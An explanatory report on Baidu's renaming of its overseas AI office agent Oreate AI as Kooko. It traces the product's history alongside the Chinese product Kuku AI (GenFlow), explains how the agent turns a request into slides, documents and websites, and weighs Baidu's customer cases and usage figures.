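# Kooko: Baidu's AI office agent for users outside China

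## What did Baidu announce on September 21, 2026?

On September 21, 2026, the Chinese technology company Baidu renamed Oreate AI, its AI agent for office work, to Kooko. It announced the new name at AI Day, an occasional Baidu press event. Baidu sells the product, which was then about a year old, to users outside China. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and Kooko produces a finished file, such as a report, slide deck, spreadsheet, website or short video.

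Baidu introduced a desktop client and a mobile app along with the new name, and said it would speed up the sale of its AI office products abroad. Lucia (2026), in *Baidu's Global AI Push Takes Shape in Kooko, Built Around Deliverables*, a report for the technology site TechNode, calls the change "a global brand upgrade", which is close to Baidu's own wording. Baidu rebranded and expanded a product it already sold. It did not release a new language model, the kind of system that generates text and code in such products. The bigger technical change had come in May, when Baidu rebuilt Oreate AI as a general-purpose agent.

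The fullest account of the day is 紫牛新闻's *持续深耕国内外AI办公赛道，库库AI全球AI办公月活超4000万* (2026), from a Nanjing newspaper's news service. It reads like Baidu's press copy, including the superlatives, and quotes no outside testers, so it is a good record of what Baidu announced but not of how well any of it works.

Wang Ying, the Baidu vice-president in charge of the product, explained at the event why the company had renamed Oreate as Kooko. In *从Oreate到Kooko*, an article for the Chinese site DoNews, 李 (2026) quotes her as saying that Baidu wanted one brand across its overseas markets and was about to release standalone apps anyway. Foreigners also kept asking whether Oreate began with an O or a C. In August Baidu had settled on Kuku AI (库库AI) as the name of the version for China. Wang's team then listed variations on that name, tried them on overseas users and chose Kooko, which people could spell. The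 Chinese name plays on the slang phrase "kuku干活", roughly "working away flat out", as Wang explained in 智东西's *刚刚！百度甩出AI办公大招，库库AI双端上线，月活超2500万* (2026).

The desktop client and the app add to the online workspace that Oreate AI's customers already had. A desktop client matters because people keep much of their work on their own computers. Lucia lists closer integration between local and cloud-based work as one difference between Kooko and the original Oreate AI. Baidu says Kooko has users in nearly 200 countries and regions. Neither Lucia nor 李 gives subscription prices or names the operating systems the desktop client supports.

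### Baidu and the group that makes Kooko

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine, and its shares trade on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong. Its main app had 604 million monthly users in September 2026, according to 东方财富网's *百度集团：第三季度AI应用收入26亿元* (2026). Baidu grew by selling advertising, but that business has weakened, and Baidu (2026) described itself in its third-quarter results as "a leading AI company with strong Internet foundation". It rents out computing power, runs driverless taxis and develops language models under the name ERNIE. Kooko is an application rather than one of these models.

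The product grew out of two older services. Baidu Wenku began as a document library where people share and look up reports, templates and coursework. Since 2023, Baidu has rebuilt it as a service that writes documents and makes slides with AI. Baidu Netdisk, which Baidu calls Baidu Drive in English, stores files online, like Dropbox or Google Drive. Both make money mainly from subscriptions. Together they had nearly 300 million monthly users in late 2025, according to 星岛头条's *百度据报整合文库及网盘为新事业群 拟推新AI应用* (2026).

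Until January 2026 both services belonged to Baidu's Mobile Ecosystem Group, which runs its advertising business. Baidu then moved them into a new unit, the Personal Super Intelligence Group, to "accelerate AI application innovation", according to its stock exchange filing. The new group makes both Kooko and Kuku AI. Its president, Wang Ying, reports directly to Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive. 星岛头条 cites people at Baidu who saw Wenku and Netdisk as among the businesses that had adopted AI most successfully, and who expected new AI applications from them to become a source of growth.

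Adam Wen, the group's head of overseas business, made many of the statements about Kooko in September. Chinese reports give his name as 文思颖 (Wen Siying). Most public information about Kooko comes from Wang, Wen or Baidu's written announcements.

The reorganisation also explains why Baidu now presents the product differently. In January 2026, Baidu Wenku (2026) still presented Oreate AI as its own "international edition", an offshoot of the document service. Since September, Baidu has presented Kooko as the overseas version of Kuku AI, an agent that draws on both Wenku and Netdisk.

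### The terms Baidu uses

An agent is an AI system that plans the steps of a task and carries them out with tools. If someone asks for help with a household budget, a chatbot explains how to make one, while an agent with access to their bank statements can sort the spending into categories and return a working spreadsheet. At Baidu's developer conference in May, Robin Li described the change from chatbots to agents as a move from "passive responders to autonomous executors" (Baidu, 2026).

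The agent harness is the software around the language model. It gives the model tools, files and memory, and runs the steps in order. A developer can replace the model without rebuilding the harness. Wang told reporters that Baidu's two products, Kooko and Kuku AI, share one framework, while the models, data and adjustments for local habits can differ by region.

A deliverable is a finished file or site that the user can hand to someone else, such as a sales presentation rather than a page of tips on giving one.

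Skills and connectors extend what an agent can do. A skill is a packaged set of instructions and tools for one kind of work, which the agent uses when a task calls for it. Baidu released version 4.0 of GenFlow, the earlier name of Kuku AI, with ready-made skills for slides, spreadsheets and creative writing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】百度文庫網盤發布通用智能體GenFlow4.0，為首個全端可用「AI工作台」* (2026). A connector lets the agent read from another service or act in it. With a connector to a cloud drive, for instance, an agent could fetch last year's price list without the user having to download and re-upload the file.

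Monthly active users (MAU) are the people who used a product at least once in a given month. Baidu's September figure of 604 million for its app counts each person once, however often they opened it. Baidu did not tie its figure for Kooko, more than 10 million overseas users, to a month, so it may include people who tried the product once and left. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is current subscription income projected over a year. If 1,000 customers each pay $10 a month, the ARR is $120,000, even if half of them cancel the following month. Baidu has said how fast Kooko's ARR is growing, but it did not announce the amount.

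### What a user can ask for

Kooko mainly does ordinary office work. It can research a subject, analyse the results and turn them into a document, presentation, spreadsheet or code. It can draw on public material and on private files the user has authorised it to read. The user can then edit the result in an Office-style editor inside Kooko, so they don't have to copy material back and forth between a search engine, a cloud drive, a word processor and a chatbot. Kooko also keeps the user's edits, preferences and finished projects as context for later tasks.

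Baidu used three customers to show the range of work Kooko can do. One, a freelancer who runs a digital marketing studio in Brazil, had an order from a burger shop. From a simple brief, Kooko produced a landing page, a logo, a ten-second vertical video and a slide deck for the pitch. The job paid about 650 yuan, Li reports, and the freelancer later turned the material into a standard proposal to sell to other small businesses.

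A customer in Colombia wanted to build a financial management app for small companies. Over 17 rounds of conversation, the customer used Kooko to research the market, prototype the app, and produce marketing posters, an investor pitch script, a short video and draft articles of association for the company. The last customer, an estate agent in France who deals in expensive homes, used it to write a property valuation, arrange the data in a dashboard and design promotional material.

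Baidu chose these cases and did not name the people in them. They show the range of work the company wants Kooko to do, from logo design to company law. Baidu did not say how many drafts the work took or whether a lawyer reviewed the articles of association.

### What belonged to Kuku AI

Baidu used the same event to present news about Kuku AI in China, and press reports often fail to distinguish the two products. For example, 紫牛新闻 attributes the headline figure of more than 40 million monthly users of AI office tools worldwide to "Kuku AI", while the Hong Kong wire report, etnet's *【ＡＩ】百度庫庫AI發力全球AI辦公，海外版Kooko用戶逾千萬* (2026), attributes it to Kuku AI and Kooko combined. The etnet report also follows its description of Kooko's features with a network of 7,000 partner companies and more than 100 million connected devices. Both belong to Netdisk, and Baidu spoke of extending the partnerships to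 its AI office products in the future.

In September, Baidu also announced a large upgrade to the enterprise edition of Kuku AI, but it mentioned no enterprise edition of Kooko. Baidu had introduced the Kuku AI edition in China on August 14, together with standalone Kuku AI apps. The edition connects to the business version of Netdisk, so it can use a company's existing files as background for each task. It also gives the company its own workspace, with detailed permissions and a record of operations that managers can audit. It links to Chinese workplace apps such as Feishu and DingTalk, and to Notion and Figma, which are popular in the West.

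| | Kooko | Kuku AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Outside China | China |
| Earlier name | Oreate AI, until September 21, 2026 | GenFlow, until August 14, 2026 |
| News on September 21 | New name, desktop client, mobile app | Upgraded enterprise edition, package for education and research |
| Additions that Baidu counted | None | 51 connectors, 310 skills and 457 AI "experts", all in the enterprise edition |
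| Academic sources | None named | CNKI (a Chinese journal database) and Elsevier, in the enterprise edition |

网易智能's *百度：库库AI全球AI办公月活超4000万 海外版Kooko用户破千万* (2026) distinguishes Kooko from Kuku AI more carefully than most reports, and covers the connectors and skills in a separate paragraph on business services in China. Baidu also advertised libraries that day, including 1.8 billion public reports and 750 million journal articles, which it described as resources of Kuku AI. It did not say how much of that material Kooko subscribers can use. Wang said that the data differ by region, so Kooko may not include all of it.

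Readers could easily confuse Kooko with Baidu's other agents. DuMate, first released in March 2026, is a general-purpose agent that can read a computer's screen and operate its software. In late August Baidu gave DuMate 15 sets of tools for particular industries, according to Caixin's *Baidu Shifts AI Agent Dumate Toward Industry-Specific Workflows* (2026), so it too now competes for office workers, though in China. Baidu also sells MeDo abroad, an agent that builds software for people who cannot write code. MeDo is the international version of Baidu's Miaoda.

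### Plans and later news

Baidu also described its plans for Kooko over the following year. According to 李, the company plans to add more skills for particular countries and professions, some built with help from local experts and online influencers, and to spend more on connectors for services that people outside China already use. It also intends to give each user a persistent "sandbox", a private working area where the system would keep that person's habits and preferences for longer, and to continue work on automated routines that users can run repeatedly. 李 gives no dates within the year for any of these plans.

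Baidu's larger announcements since then have been about other products. etnet's *【ＡＩ】百度發布兩款文心應用模型，李彥宏：堅持模體並行、協同進化* (2026), a report on the company's annual Baidu World conference on November 12, covers AI chips, driverless cars and new ERNIE models for applications, but does not mention Kooko. The same month, Baidu released a preview of another model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which it promotes for uses including office work and video creation. Kooko's customers pay for both, but Baidu's summary of the model does not connect it with Kooko.

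## Where did Kooko come from?

Kooko began as Oreate, a writing tool for students and teachers. It now shares its framework with GenFlow, an agent that Baidu built into Wenku and Netdisk in China. Baidu developed the two under unrelated names for more than a year. In May 2026, it rebuilt Oreate as a general-purpose agent, and in August and September it gave the two products matching names.

| Date | Oreate, later Kooko | GenFlow, later Kuku AI |
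|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Version 1.0, for academic writing | |
| April 2025 | | Version 1.0 |
| August 2025 | | Version 2.0 |
| September 25, 2025 | Launch on Product Hunt as a general workspace | |
| November 13, 2025 | Baidu presents Oreate at its annual conference | Version 3.0 |
| January 21, 2026 | Ding Yuxi becomes global ambassador | |
| April 27, 2026 | | Version 4.0 |
| May 2026 | New general-purpose agent architecture | |
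| August 14, 2026 | | New name, Kuku AI |
| September 21, 2026 | New name, Kooko | |

### From essays to slide decks

The October 2024 date comes from someone who signed as "Morris, co-founder and product lead of Oreate" and introduced the product on Product Hunt, a website where makers present new products and visitors vote for their favorites. In that introduction, Product Hunt's *Oreate*, Morris says the team released OreateAI 1.0 to help students and educators with academic research writing. 李 gives the same original purpose.

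Morris had worked as a technology analyst and spent nearly a decade working in PowerPoint and Word. Some of that time went into learning how consultants build an argument, and much of it into formatting. In 2025, after using newer language models, Morris decided that they were now better than human analysts at gathering information, reasoning and presenting data visually. The models created visuals by writing code and could generate content to suit each user, whereas older slide tools relied on handmade templates. Programmers already had AI coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code, and Morris wanted an equivalent for people who write reports and presentations. The team spent several months rebuilding Oreate along these lines.

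The result, Oreate, was an "all-in-one AI workspace" for professionals as well as students and researchers. It made slides, research reports and essays, and Morris's team also suggested using it for business proposals, marketing plans and travel guides. It was advertised as doing three days' work in three minutes. Tools for images, podcasts and video were to follow within weeks. Morris named Google Workspace, Microsoft Office and the design service Canva as the giants that Oreate could disrupt.

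Product Hunt's awards page, *Oreate* (2025), dates Oreate's launch to September 25, 2025, and ranks it first for the day and second for the week. Those rankings show that Oreate caught the attention of people who follow new technology products, but they are little evidence of how many went on to use it or whether it worked well. Baidu has cited the daily ranking ever since. In September 2026, both 网易智能 and 紫牛新闻 credited the award to Kooko, a name Baidu adopted only a year after the launch.

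One commenter on the launch still described Oreate as an academic writing tool despite its new purpose, according to the copy of the launch kept by hunted.space.

### When did Baidu say it owned Oreate?

Neither Morris's launch text for Oreate nor the comments on it mention Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies. The text refers to a "co-founder" and talks of disrupting giants, so it reads like the introduction to a small start-up. The commenters asked about prices and about rivals such as Gamma, another AI slide maker.

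Baidu made the connection public seven weeks later, if not before. On November 13, 2025, in a press release for its annual conference, Baidu (2025) introduced Oreate as "its one-stop AI workspace for study and productivity", designed for the international market. By then Oreate could also make images, videos and podcasts, as Morris had promised. The release is slightly inconsistent about how far along the product was, listing Oreate among the products that Baidu planned to bring to global markets but also giving it more than 1.2 million users there.

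From then on, Baidu was open about its connection to Kooko. Baidu Wenku cited the Product Hunt ranking in January 2026 as evidence of its own progress abroad.

The word "co-founder" could mean that Morris led a team inside Baidu and borrowed a start-up title, or that Baidu took over a company Morris had helped to found. The first explanation fits Baidu's later accounts better, since in them Baidu says that Wenku and Netdisk launched Oreate and mentions no acquisition. But Baidu doesn't mention Morris in them either, so the question isn't settled. Lucia names the Personal Super Intelligence Group as the unit that launched Oreate in 2025, but Baidu formed that group only in January 2026. Lucia was presumably using the current name for the people who ran Wenku and Netdisk at the time.

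### An ambassador and a rebuild

On January 21, 2026, Baidu Wenku made the Chinese actor Ding Yuxi its first global ambassador, a role that also covered Oreate AI. Ding, who stars in the series *Fight for Love* and *Love Game in Eastern Fantasy*, had been Wenku's brand ambassador since 2025. As evidence of his appeal abroad, the company cited an endorsement deal with Versace and a bilingual speech at a United Nations climate conference. It said the speech drew 18 million views in 48 hours.

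In the same announcement, Baidu reported strong interest in Oreate from Europe, North America, Southeast Asia and the Middle East after the September launch. It did not mention Latin America, which it had made its main target by the following September.

The larger change came in May 2026, when Baidu moved Oreate to what it calls a general-purpose agent architecture. Baidu had already said in November that Oreate had a "multi-agent architecture" that could carry a job from start to finish, so the new label doesn't explain much by itself. According to 李, many of Oreate's functions had been separate, so a user went to one to make slides and to another to make a picture, but after May Oreate could take on a longer task, divide it into steps and combine several functions in one deliverable.

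Adam Wen, who runs the overseas business, said that Baidu got the idea from watching its users. People making a presentation often found halfway through that they needed to replace or improve the pictures. Others used the coding function to make charts or build websites. Wen concluded that users did not care which function they had started from, as long as the work could continue. He also said that after the rebuild people used the product more deeply, and more of them stayed and paid. He gave no figures, and Baidu was changing other things about Oreate during the same months, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the new architecture.

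### GenFlow in China

Baidu released GenFlow 1.0 in April 2025 as an agent for complex, multi-step tasks. 紫牛新闻 calls it the first general-purpose agent to explore office work, a claim that presumably comes from Baidu. The article does not list what this version could do.

Baidu (2025) announced version 2.0 on August 18 and said that GenFlow could now run more than 100 agents at once, each working on part of a job. A user could ask for a marketing campaign, its artwork and a conference presentation, and get them all from one run. Baidu claimed that this cut the time for complex tasks from hours to under three minutes. Oreate's launch text, about five weeks later, contained a similar promise.

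The August version also let users pause the work at any stage, change the instructions or edit the results. Baidu contrasted this with agents that show only the finished product. GenFlow 2.0 could search 680 million academic publications in Baidu Scholar, 1.4 billion documents in Wenku and any Netdisk files the user had approved. It looked up relevant documents before writing, and its agents checked one another's answers. Baidu said these steps reduced hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, but it did not publish an error rate. Baidu also built GenFlow into the operating system of phones made by Honor, a Chinese manufacturer.

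Baidu released GenFlow 3.0 on November 13, 2025, at the conference where it presented Oreate. This version had a better memory and could take in and produce combinations of text, images, sound and video. According to gmt8press (2025), Baidu had developed its own editor for such mixed material. Baidu said GenFlow had more than 20 million users and called it the world's largest general-purpose agent.

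Baidu unveiled GenFlow 4.0 on April 27, 2026, aiming to reduce how much users had to spell out. The Tech Outlook's *Baidu Unveils GenFlow 4.0 with Proactive Thinking, Memory Upgrade, and Office Agent* (2026) gives the example of "Prepare for my Monday meeting", an instruction for which GenFlow works out the steps itself. GenFlow could remember a person's style and past files across phone and computer. One instruction could also start separate agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint to analyse figures in a spreadsheet, summarise them in a document and make slides from the summary.

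The April release also let users install OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, from within Netdisk with one click. They could then start a task on a phone and have the agent carry it out on their computer, using files they had authorised, according to etnet. Netdisk offered groups a shared "Team Space", which more than 10,000 organisations were already using in a limited release.

etnet credits GenFlow 4.0 with 100 million monthly users on the very day that Baidu released it. The Tech Outlook attributes the figure to the whole family of GenFlow tools, which makes more sense. Even that number covers much more than office work. In August, China Daily reported the same 100 million for GenFlow overall and more than 25 million for Baidu's AI office products.

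### How the two products came together

GenFlow and Oreate both came out of Wenku. GenFlow 2.0 ran on an architecture that Wenku had developed, and Baidu described Oreate as Wenku's international edition, so the two may have shared parts from early on. Baidu has not said exactly when they began to share a framework, but the most likely time is Oreate's rebuild in May, soon after the release of GenFlow 4.0.

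Until the summer of 2026, people in China used GenFlow mainly through Wenku and Netdisk. On July 16, Yicai's *百度文库、网盘将亮相WAIC2026 GenFlow将面向专业人群升级上线独立AI产品* (2026) relayed a report, based on unnamed insiders, that Baidu would release GenFlow as a standalone product with its own website and desktop client, meant for professionals in fields such as finance and education. Finance was to come first, and invited testers would get access at the end of July.

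Baidu launched the standalone product as Kuku AI on August 14, for office workers in general. ChinaTechNews' *Baidu Rebrands GenFlow as 'Kuku AI,' Launches Standalone Workspace App* (2026) describes this as a strategic shift, in which Baidu gathered the AI features of Wenku and Netdisk into an independent workspace. Besides office files, Kuku AI could make podcasts, mind maps and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one).

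The Chinese name came first, and the overseas name followed from it. Wang wanted a single brand abroad and had also found that the old name, "Oreate", took too much explaining, probably because it looks like "create" with the wrong first letter. A confusing name is a bigger problem for an app that people have to find by typing its name into a store, and Baidu was about to release one. That would help explain why Baidu changed the name after tolerating it for a year.

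The spelling problem gave Wang's team a reason to choose a new name, but not Kooko in particular. The team considered only variations on Kuku, so any choice would have linked the overseas product to the Chinese one. Wang said users abroad welcomed Kooko and could switch to it easily, but Baidu did not say how many people it had asked or which other names they had seen.

### How old is Kooko?

Morris dates the product to October 2024, but Baidu's announcements give a later date. 紫牛新闻 says that Wenku and Netdisk launched Oreate in 2025, and Lucia and etnet both wrote in September 2026 that it had come out "last year".

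The simplest explanation is that Baidu counts from the all-in-one workspace of September 2025 and leaves out the academic tool. That doesn't quite fit Baidu Wenku's January announcement, which puts Oreate's debut in 2025 but calls the September release "a major upgrade", implying that an earlier version was already on sale. Perhaps Baidu began offering the academic tool abroad in early 2025, or whoever wrote the announcement did not know about the 2024 release. Morris, who said they had led the work, gave the more specific of the two accounts.

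The starting date affects how fast Kooko appears to have grown. Baidu says Kooko passed 10 million overseas users within a year of launch, but it took nearly two years if you count from October 2024. Most of the growth was recent in either case. If Baidu counted users the same way both times, Oreate had 1.2 million in November 2025 and gained at least 8.8 million more in the next ten months.

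## How does Kooko turn a request into finished work?

Kooko breaks a request into steps, runs each step with a suitable tool and combines the results into a file that the user can edit. Baidu has explained these stages in press material and interviews, usually in a sentence or two each. It has said more about Kuku AI, the Chinese version, which is a reasonable guide to how Kooko works because the two share a framework, except where a feature depends on Chinese data or services. Readers looking for a technical paper may find *DuMate-DeepResearch* on Baidu's *Qianfan-VL* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Judging by its title, that paper is about DuMate, a separate Baidu agent.

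### One task from start to finish

Suppose the owner of three cafés wants a presentation about last quarter's sales to show to a bank. The owner has a spreadsheet of daily takings and some photographs, and wants to compare the cafés with the local market.

The owner starts by describing the job in ordinary language. In Wenku and Netdisk, Baidu has put search, office work and creative tasks behind a single entry point, as 智东西 reported in August, so users there don't have to choose a tool first.

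Next, the harness in an agent of this kind typically sends the language model the request and a list of the tools it can call, and the model plans the steps. For the café presentation, these would include adding up the takings, finding market figures, drawing charts and writing the slides. Some steps depend on others, so the agent has to add up the takings before it can chart them. A mistake in the plan can spoil the finished work. If the model takes "last quarter" to mean the wrong three months, all the charts will be wrong even if the charting tool works perfectly. GenFlow 2.0 let users pause a job and change the instructions, which would help correct such mistakes, but Baidu hasn't said whether Kooko does the same.

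Kooko then reads the files the owner has authorised it to use. In China, many people already keep those files in Netdisk, and Baidu promotes its team workspace there as a way to bring the agent to the data, according to etnet. But Lucia points out that people abroad often keep their work on other companies' cloud and office platforms, so Kooko needs a connector to those platforms or a copy of the file on the user's own computer. If Kooko can't reach the café owner's latest spreadsheet, the presentation may use an older one.

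For the market comparison, Kooko looks at public sources. Kuku AI's desktop client has built-in web search and sorts the results together with documents from Wenku and the user's own files. The agent can find a figure for café sales fairly easily, but it also has to judge whether the figure is recent and covers the right city.

The agent can now call its tools. Future Tools' *Oreate AI* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI products, lists several, including a slides agent, a general writing tool, image and video generators, and an AI tutor. The product also has a coding tool that can draw charts and build web pages. ChinaTechNews reports that the tools in the Chinese version can create, edit and convert files. If Kooko's tools can do the same, the café owner could turn the finished slides into a written report for the bank.

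Baidu has adjusted the slide tool for foreign tastes. Adam Wen, who runs the overseas business, told reporters that many users abroad mainly want simple slides, and that favourite colours and styles differ a lot between countries. His team spent a long time fine-tuning the results.

When the parts are ready, Kooko puts them together, and the figures in the text, charts and spreadsheet need to match. If the agent corrects a total after drawing a chart, it has to redraw the chart.

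The owner can then open the result in Kooko's online editor. In Kuku AI, a user can edit a file by hand or draw a box around part of it, such as one chart in a deck, and ask the AI to change only that part. Wang Ying, who heads the group that makes both products, said Baidu had built its editors for slides, documents and spreadsheets long before. 李 considers this an important reason Kooko could expand quickly, since those three file types are still the most widely used in offices abroad.

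Finally, Kooko stores the owner's changes and preferences. Next quarter's presentation might then start with the right colours and the same set of charts.

### Why one agent replaced separate tools

Before the May rebuild, many of Oreate's functions were separate. Someone who wanted a picture for a slide would have had to leave the slide tool, describe the subject again to the image tool and bring the picture back.

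Wen's team saw users run into these boundaries when slides needed pictures or a conversation led to a website. A menu of separate tools suits people who know from the start what a job involves, but many find out as they go. An agent can add another tool partway through without making them start again. Lucia adds that Baidu put more effort into coding and site-building after people began making websites.

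The main advantage of having one agent in charge is that it can pass information from one step to the next. After writing a slide about iced coffee, for example, it can request a picture of iced coffee that matches the deck's colours and fits the shape of the empty space. With a separate image tool, the user would have to type in those details.

Since May, the agent has been able to choose and combine the specialised tools, which users previously had to do themselves. Future Tools still listed the tools individually in a directory entry dated August.

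However, when an agent moves material from one tool to the next, a mistake can travel further before anyone sees it. People who do this themselves usually look at the material on the way and may notice a wrong number, but an agent moves it without that pause. Baidu's two main customer stories show where this could happen. Both are the company's own accounts, and it did not report any errors in either case.

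### The burger shop in Brazil

In the Brazilian case, the burger takeaway ordered a website, a logo, a short video and social media content for about 650 yuan. Kooko made a landing page (a single web page meant to turn visitors into customers), a logo, a vertical video and a pitch deck. The customer had not ordered the deck, and neither 李 nor 紫牛新闻, which carries Baidu's written version, mentions Kooko making any social media posts. Perhaps the freelancer wrote the posts separately, or counted the video as the social media content, since its vertical format would suit Instagram or TikTok.

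This is a good job for an agent that coordinates tools, because all the pieces need the same name, colours, menu and prices. The freelancer can give the agent those details once, and the agent can pass them to each tool. With four separate tools, the freelancer would have to enter them four times and check that the results matched.

But a mistake in the shared details also goes into everything. Here are the points where that seems most likely:

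- **The brief.** Short instructions leave gaps, and a language model may fill them with something plausible, such as opening hours or a delivery area. An invented detail could then appear on the web page and in the video.
- **The logo.** It presumably goes on the page, the video and the deck. If it turns out to resemble another restaurant's logo, the freelancer has to replace it everywhere.
- **The video.** A wrong price on a web page takes a few seconds to fix, but a wrong price in the picture may mean making the video again.
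- **The reusable proposal.** If the freelancer's standard offer to other small businesses promises something the freelancer can't deliver, each new customer gets the same promise.

The shop's owner could catch most of the factual errors, since they know the menu well. The logo is harder to check, because the owner may not know the other brands it could resemble.

Baidu gave the price of the job but not how many hours the freelancer worked or what Kooko cost to use. So the story shows that a freelancer using Kooko can deliver a varied set of files for a low-paid order, but not how much the freelancer earned per hour.

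### The app founder in Colombia

The Colombian story involves more steps. According to 李, the customer began with market research to work out who the financial app was for and which problem it should solve. The prototype, marketing material, investor pitch and articles of association (the document that sets out how a company is run) followed.

The whole process took 17 turns. A turn is one message from the user and the agent's response to it. A single response may involve many steps, so the number of turns is a better measure of how closely the customer directed the software than of how much work it did. 紫牛新闻 names six kinds of output, so each took an average of fewer than three turns, including any corrections. The customer may have made more changes by hand in the editor, which would not count as turns.

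Most of the later work depends on the research. If Kooko treated a survey of large companies as evidence about small ones, the customer might choose the wrong features for the prototype. The posters would then advertise those features, and the pitch to investors would include a market that doesn't exist. All of these items could look consistent with each other, which might make the error harder to spot.

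Correcting the research before Kooko builds on it makes the finished work more likely to be sound. Suppose the research is sound 90% of the time and, when it is, each of the five later items is sound 95% of the time. All six will then be sound about 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.70). If the customer checks the research and corrects any errors before going on, the figure rises to about 77%. These percentages are invented, as Baidu has published no error rates for Kooko, but the pattern holds for any similar chain of work.

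The Colombian customer stopped after the research to decide on a direction. That was the best time to check the findings, for example by opening the sources or asking a few small companies whether they would pay for such an app.

The articles of association carry a different kind of risk because they depend less on the market research than on Colombian company law and facts about the founders, such as who owns how much. A draft could be wrong even if all the earlier work was right, and the founders might not find out until they disagreed about something. The prototype can show investors what the screens would do, but an app that handles companies' finances also needs to be secure and keep accurate books.

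In a conversation this long, the agent also has to remember what the user decided early on. If the customer changed the app's name in the fifth turn, the company documents in a later turn need to use the new name. The enterprise edition of Kuku AI passes the conclusions of one task directly to the next, which 智东西 describes as a benefit for teams. This saves them from explaining everything again, but it also passes on any wrong conclusions.

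### Sub-agents, skills and connectors

Baidu says Kooko combines four general capabilities with local tools and ways of working. As etnet reported in September, the four are personalised memory, skills for particular fields, links between a user's devices and the cloud, and Office editing. Kooko also shares a harness with Kuku AI, so it probably divides up its work the same way.

Kooko uses sub-agents, such as its Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents, to handle different parts of a larger job. Running them in parallel saves time when the parts are independent, like the burger shop's logo and the text of its web page. It helps less with the café owner's presentation, because the slides depend on totals from the spreadsheet. Two agents that start at the same time from an ambiguous instruction may also interpret it differently, and the main agent then has to detect the mismatch.

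In April, Baidu said it would release an "army" of agents at the end of May for teams that use Netdisk. The agents would work on a job in parallel and deliver all the results within an hour. Baidu did not present the agents as a feature of Oreate.

Kuku AI arranges its skills in three layers, according to 智东西. The bottom layer holds knowledge. The middle layer holds skills from Baidu, other developers and users, who can save them from their own work. The top layer holds "experts" that Baidu is building with partners in fields such as finance and online media. An expert appears to be a ready-made agent for a profession, and several can work together as a team. Users can also add skills from open-source projects, according to etnet's April report.

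At the August launch, for example, Kuku AI produced an industry research report and a discounted cash flow model, which estimates a company's value from the money it may earn in future. A skill for this work would specify which figures to collect, how to calculate the value and which assumptions the user should be able to change. Without it, the language model would have to work out the method each time and might use different methods for different companies.

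The published numbers for these features are all for the enterprise edition of Kuku AI. 紫牛新闻 reports that the edition added 51 connectors, 310 skills, 457 experts and more than 70 expert teams in roughly the previous month. 网易智能 repeats the figures without the time period, so readers could easily mistake them for totals or for everything added in the upgrade.

Baidu hasn't given equivalent numbers for Kooko, and the Chinese ones would be a poor guide. A connector to WeCom, a Chinese workplace messaging app, is little use to a freelancer in São Paulo, though one to Notion or Figma could help. Similarly, a skill that advises on arranging a sales chart works almost anywhere, but one for Chinese company filings won't help the founder in Colombia.

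### Tracing a conclusion to its source

Baidu argues that the hardest part of AI office work is now making sure that the data are real, rather than producing the file. Kuku AI addresses this with data tracing, which lets a user follow a conclusion back through the analysis to the original evidence. If a report states that a company's profit margin fell by two points, for example, the user should be able to see how the agent calculated this, which figures it used and which document they came from, and open that document with one click. Kuku AI can also compare several sources on the same point.

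This would help with the errors in both customer stories. The Colombian founder could have quickly found out whether a figure came from a survey of small companies or large ones. Tracing has limits, because an original document can be wrong and a correct figure can support a bad argument. If an agent invents the burger shop's opening hours, there may be no source to open, though a missing source is a warning to anyone who checks. Comparing sources helps less when they all copied the number from the same place.

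Baidu calls this an industry first. AI search services already attach links to their answers, so the new part must be the record of the steps between the source and the conclusion. Baidu hasn't published a test of how often that record is complete or whether the cited passage supports the claim.

It is also unclear whether Kooko has the feature. Baidu describes tracing as part of Kuku AI and leaves it out of the four capabilities it names for Kooko, but 紫牛新闻 lists Kooko among the places where people can use Kuku AI, which suggests that Kooko users get the same features. Someone considering Kooko for financial or academic work should probably test tracing on a document whose figures they already know.

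Even Baidu's managers expect people to check the results. Zhong Hao, who runs the group's business in China, told reporters in August that he had used Kuku AI to build a system for watching the stock market, and that his investments had done better than the market. He added that AI should only be a reference and that human judgement matters most. He said Baidu planned to keep improving how Kuku AI searches for and checks financial data.

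### What Kooko remembers

Kooko uses a person's past edits, preferences and projects as context, the material a language model receives along with a request. This suggests that Kooko looks up relevant notes and files and gives them to the model, rather than retraining the model for each user. That would make memory cheaper to provide and easier to correct, because someone could edit a note without changing the model.

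The three kinds of memory can help in different ways. If the café owner keeps shortening the text on slides, Kooko could write less next time. Remembering that the owner prefers euros to dollars would save a correction in each new spreadsheet. Kooko could also copy and update last quarter's presentation, as people often do with their own old files.

Kuku AI can also save a person's habits and working methods as a personal skill. Baidu claims the next task will then match the quality of the last one exactly. That seems too strong, because language models can give different results from the same instructions, but a saved method should make the results more consistent. Kuku AI also uses the files people keep in Netdisk to learn about their interests, occupation and recent circumstances, and offers help before they ask. Kooko has less information about its users unless they connect a comparable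 collection of files.

Memory can preserve mistakes as well as good habits. If the Brazilian freelancer missed an error in the burger shop's deck, Kooko might repeat the error for the next restaurant. A freelancer also works for many customers, and the colours a burger shop likes may be wrong for a dentist's website. The enterprise edition of Kuku AI deals with part of this by giving each project its own space and saving files that people have approved. Baidu has not said whether Kooko can keep each customer's work separate in the same way, or how a user can inspect and delete what it remembers.

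### What exists and what Baidu has planned

Most of Baidu's plans for Kooko extend something that it already has, and Kuku AI gives some idea of what they could look like.

| | Kooko in September 2026 | Kuku AI by September 2026 | Plans for Kooko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Edits, preferences and past projects | Also saves habits as personal skills | A persistent sandbox for each user |
| Skills | Skills for particular fields, number unknown | Hundreds of expert skills in August, with 310 more skills added to the enterprise edition by September | Skills for particular countries and professions |
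| Connectors | Links to local and cloud files, number unknown | 51 added to the enterprise edition | More links to services that people use abroad |
| Repeated work | Past projects serve as context | Scheduled tasks | Further work on reusable workflows |
| Data tracing | Unconfirmed | Yes | None announced |

A sandbox is usually a closed-off area where a program can run code and handle files without affecting anything else. Many agents get a new one for each task and lose it afterwards, but a persistent sandbox would still be there the next day, with the user's files and settings. Baidu already describes Kooko's memory as long-term, and 李's account of the sandbox is mostly about keeping habits and preferences for longer, so Baidu will need to explain what the sandbox adds. Perhaps it would keep working files and tools as well as notes.

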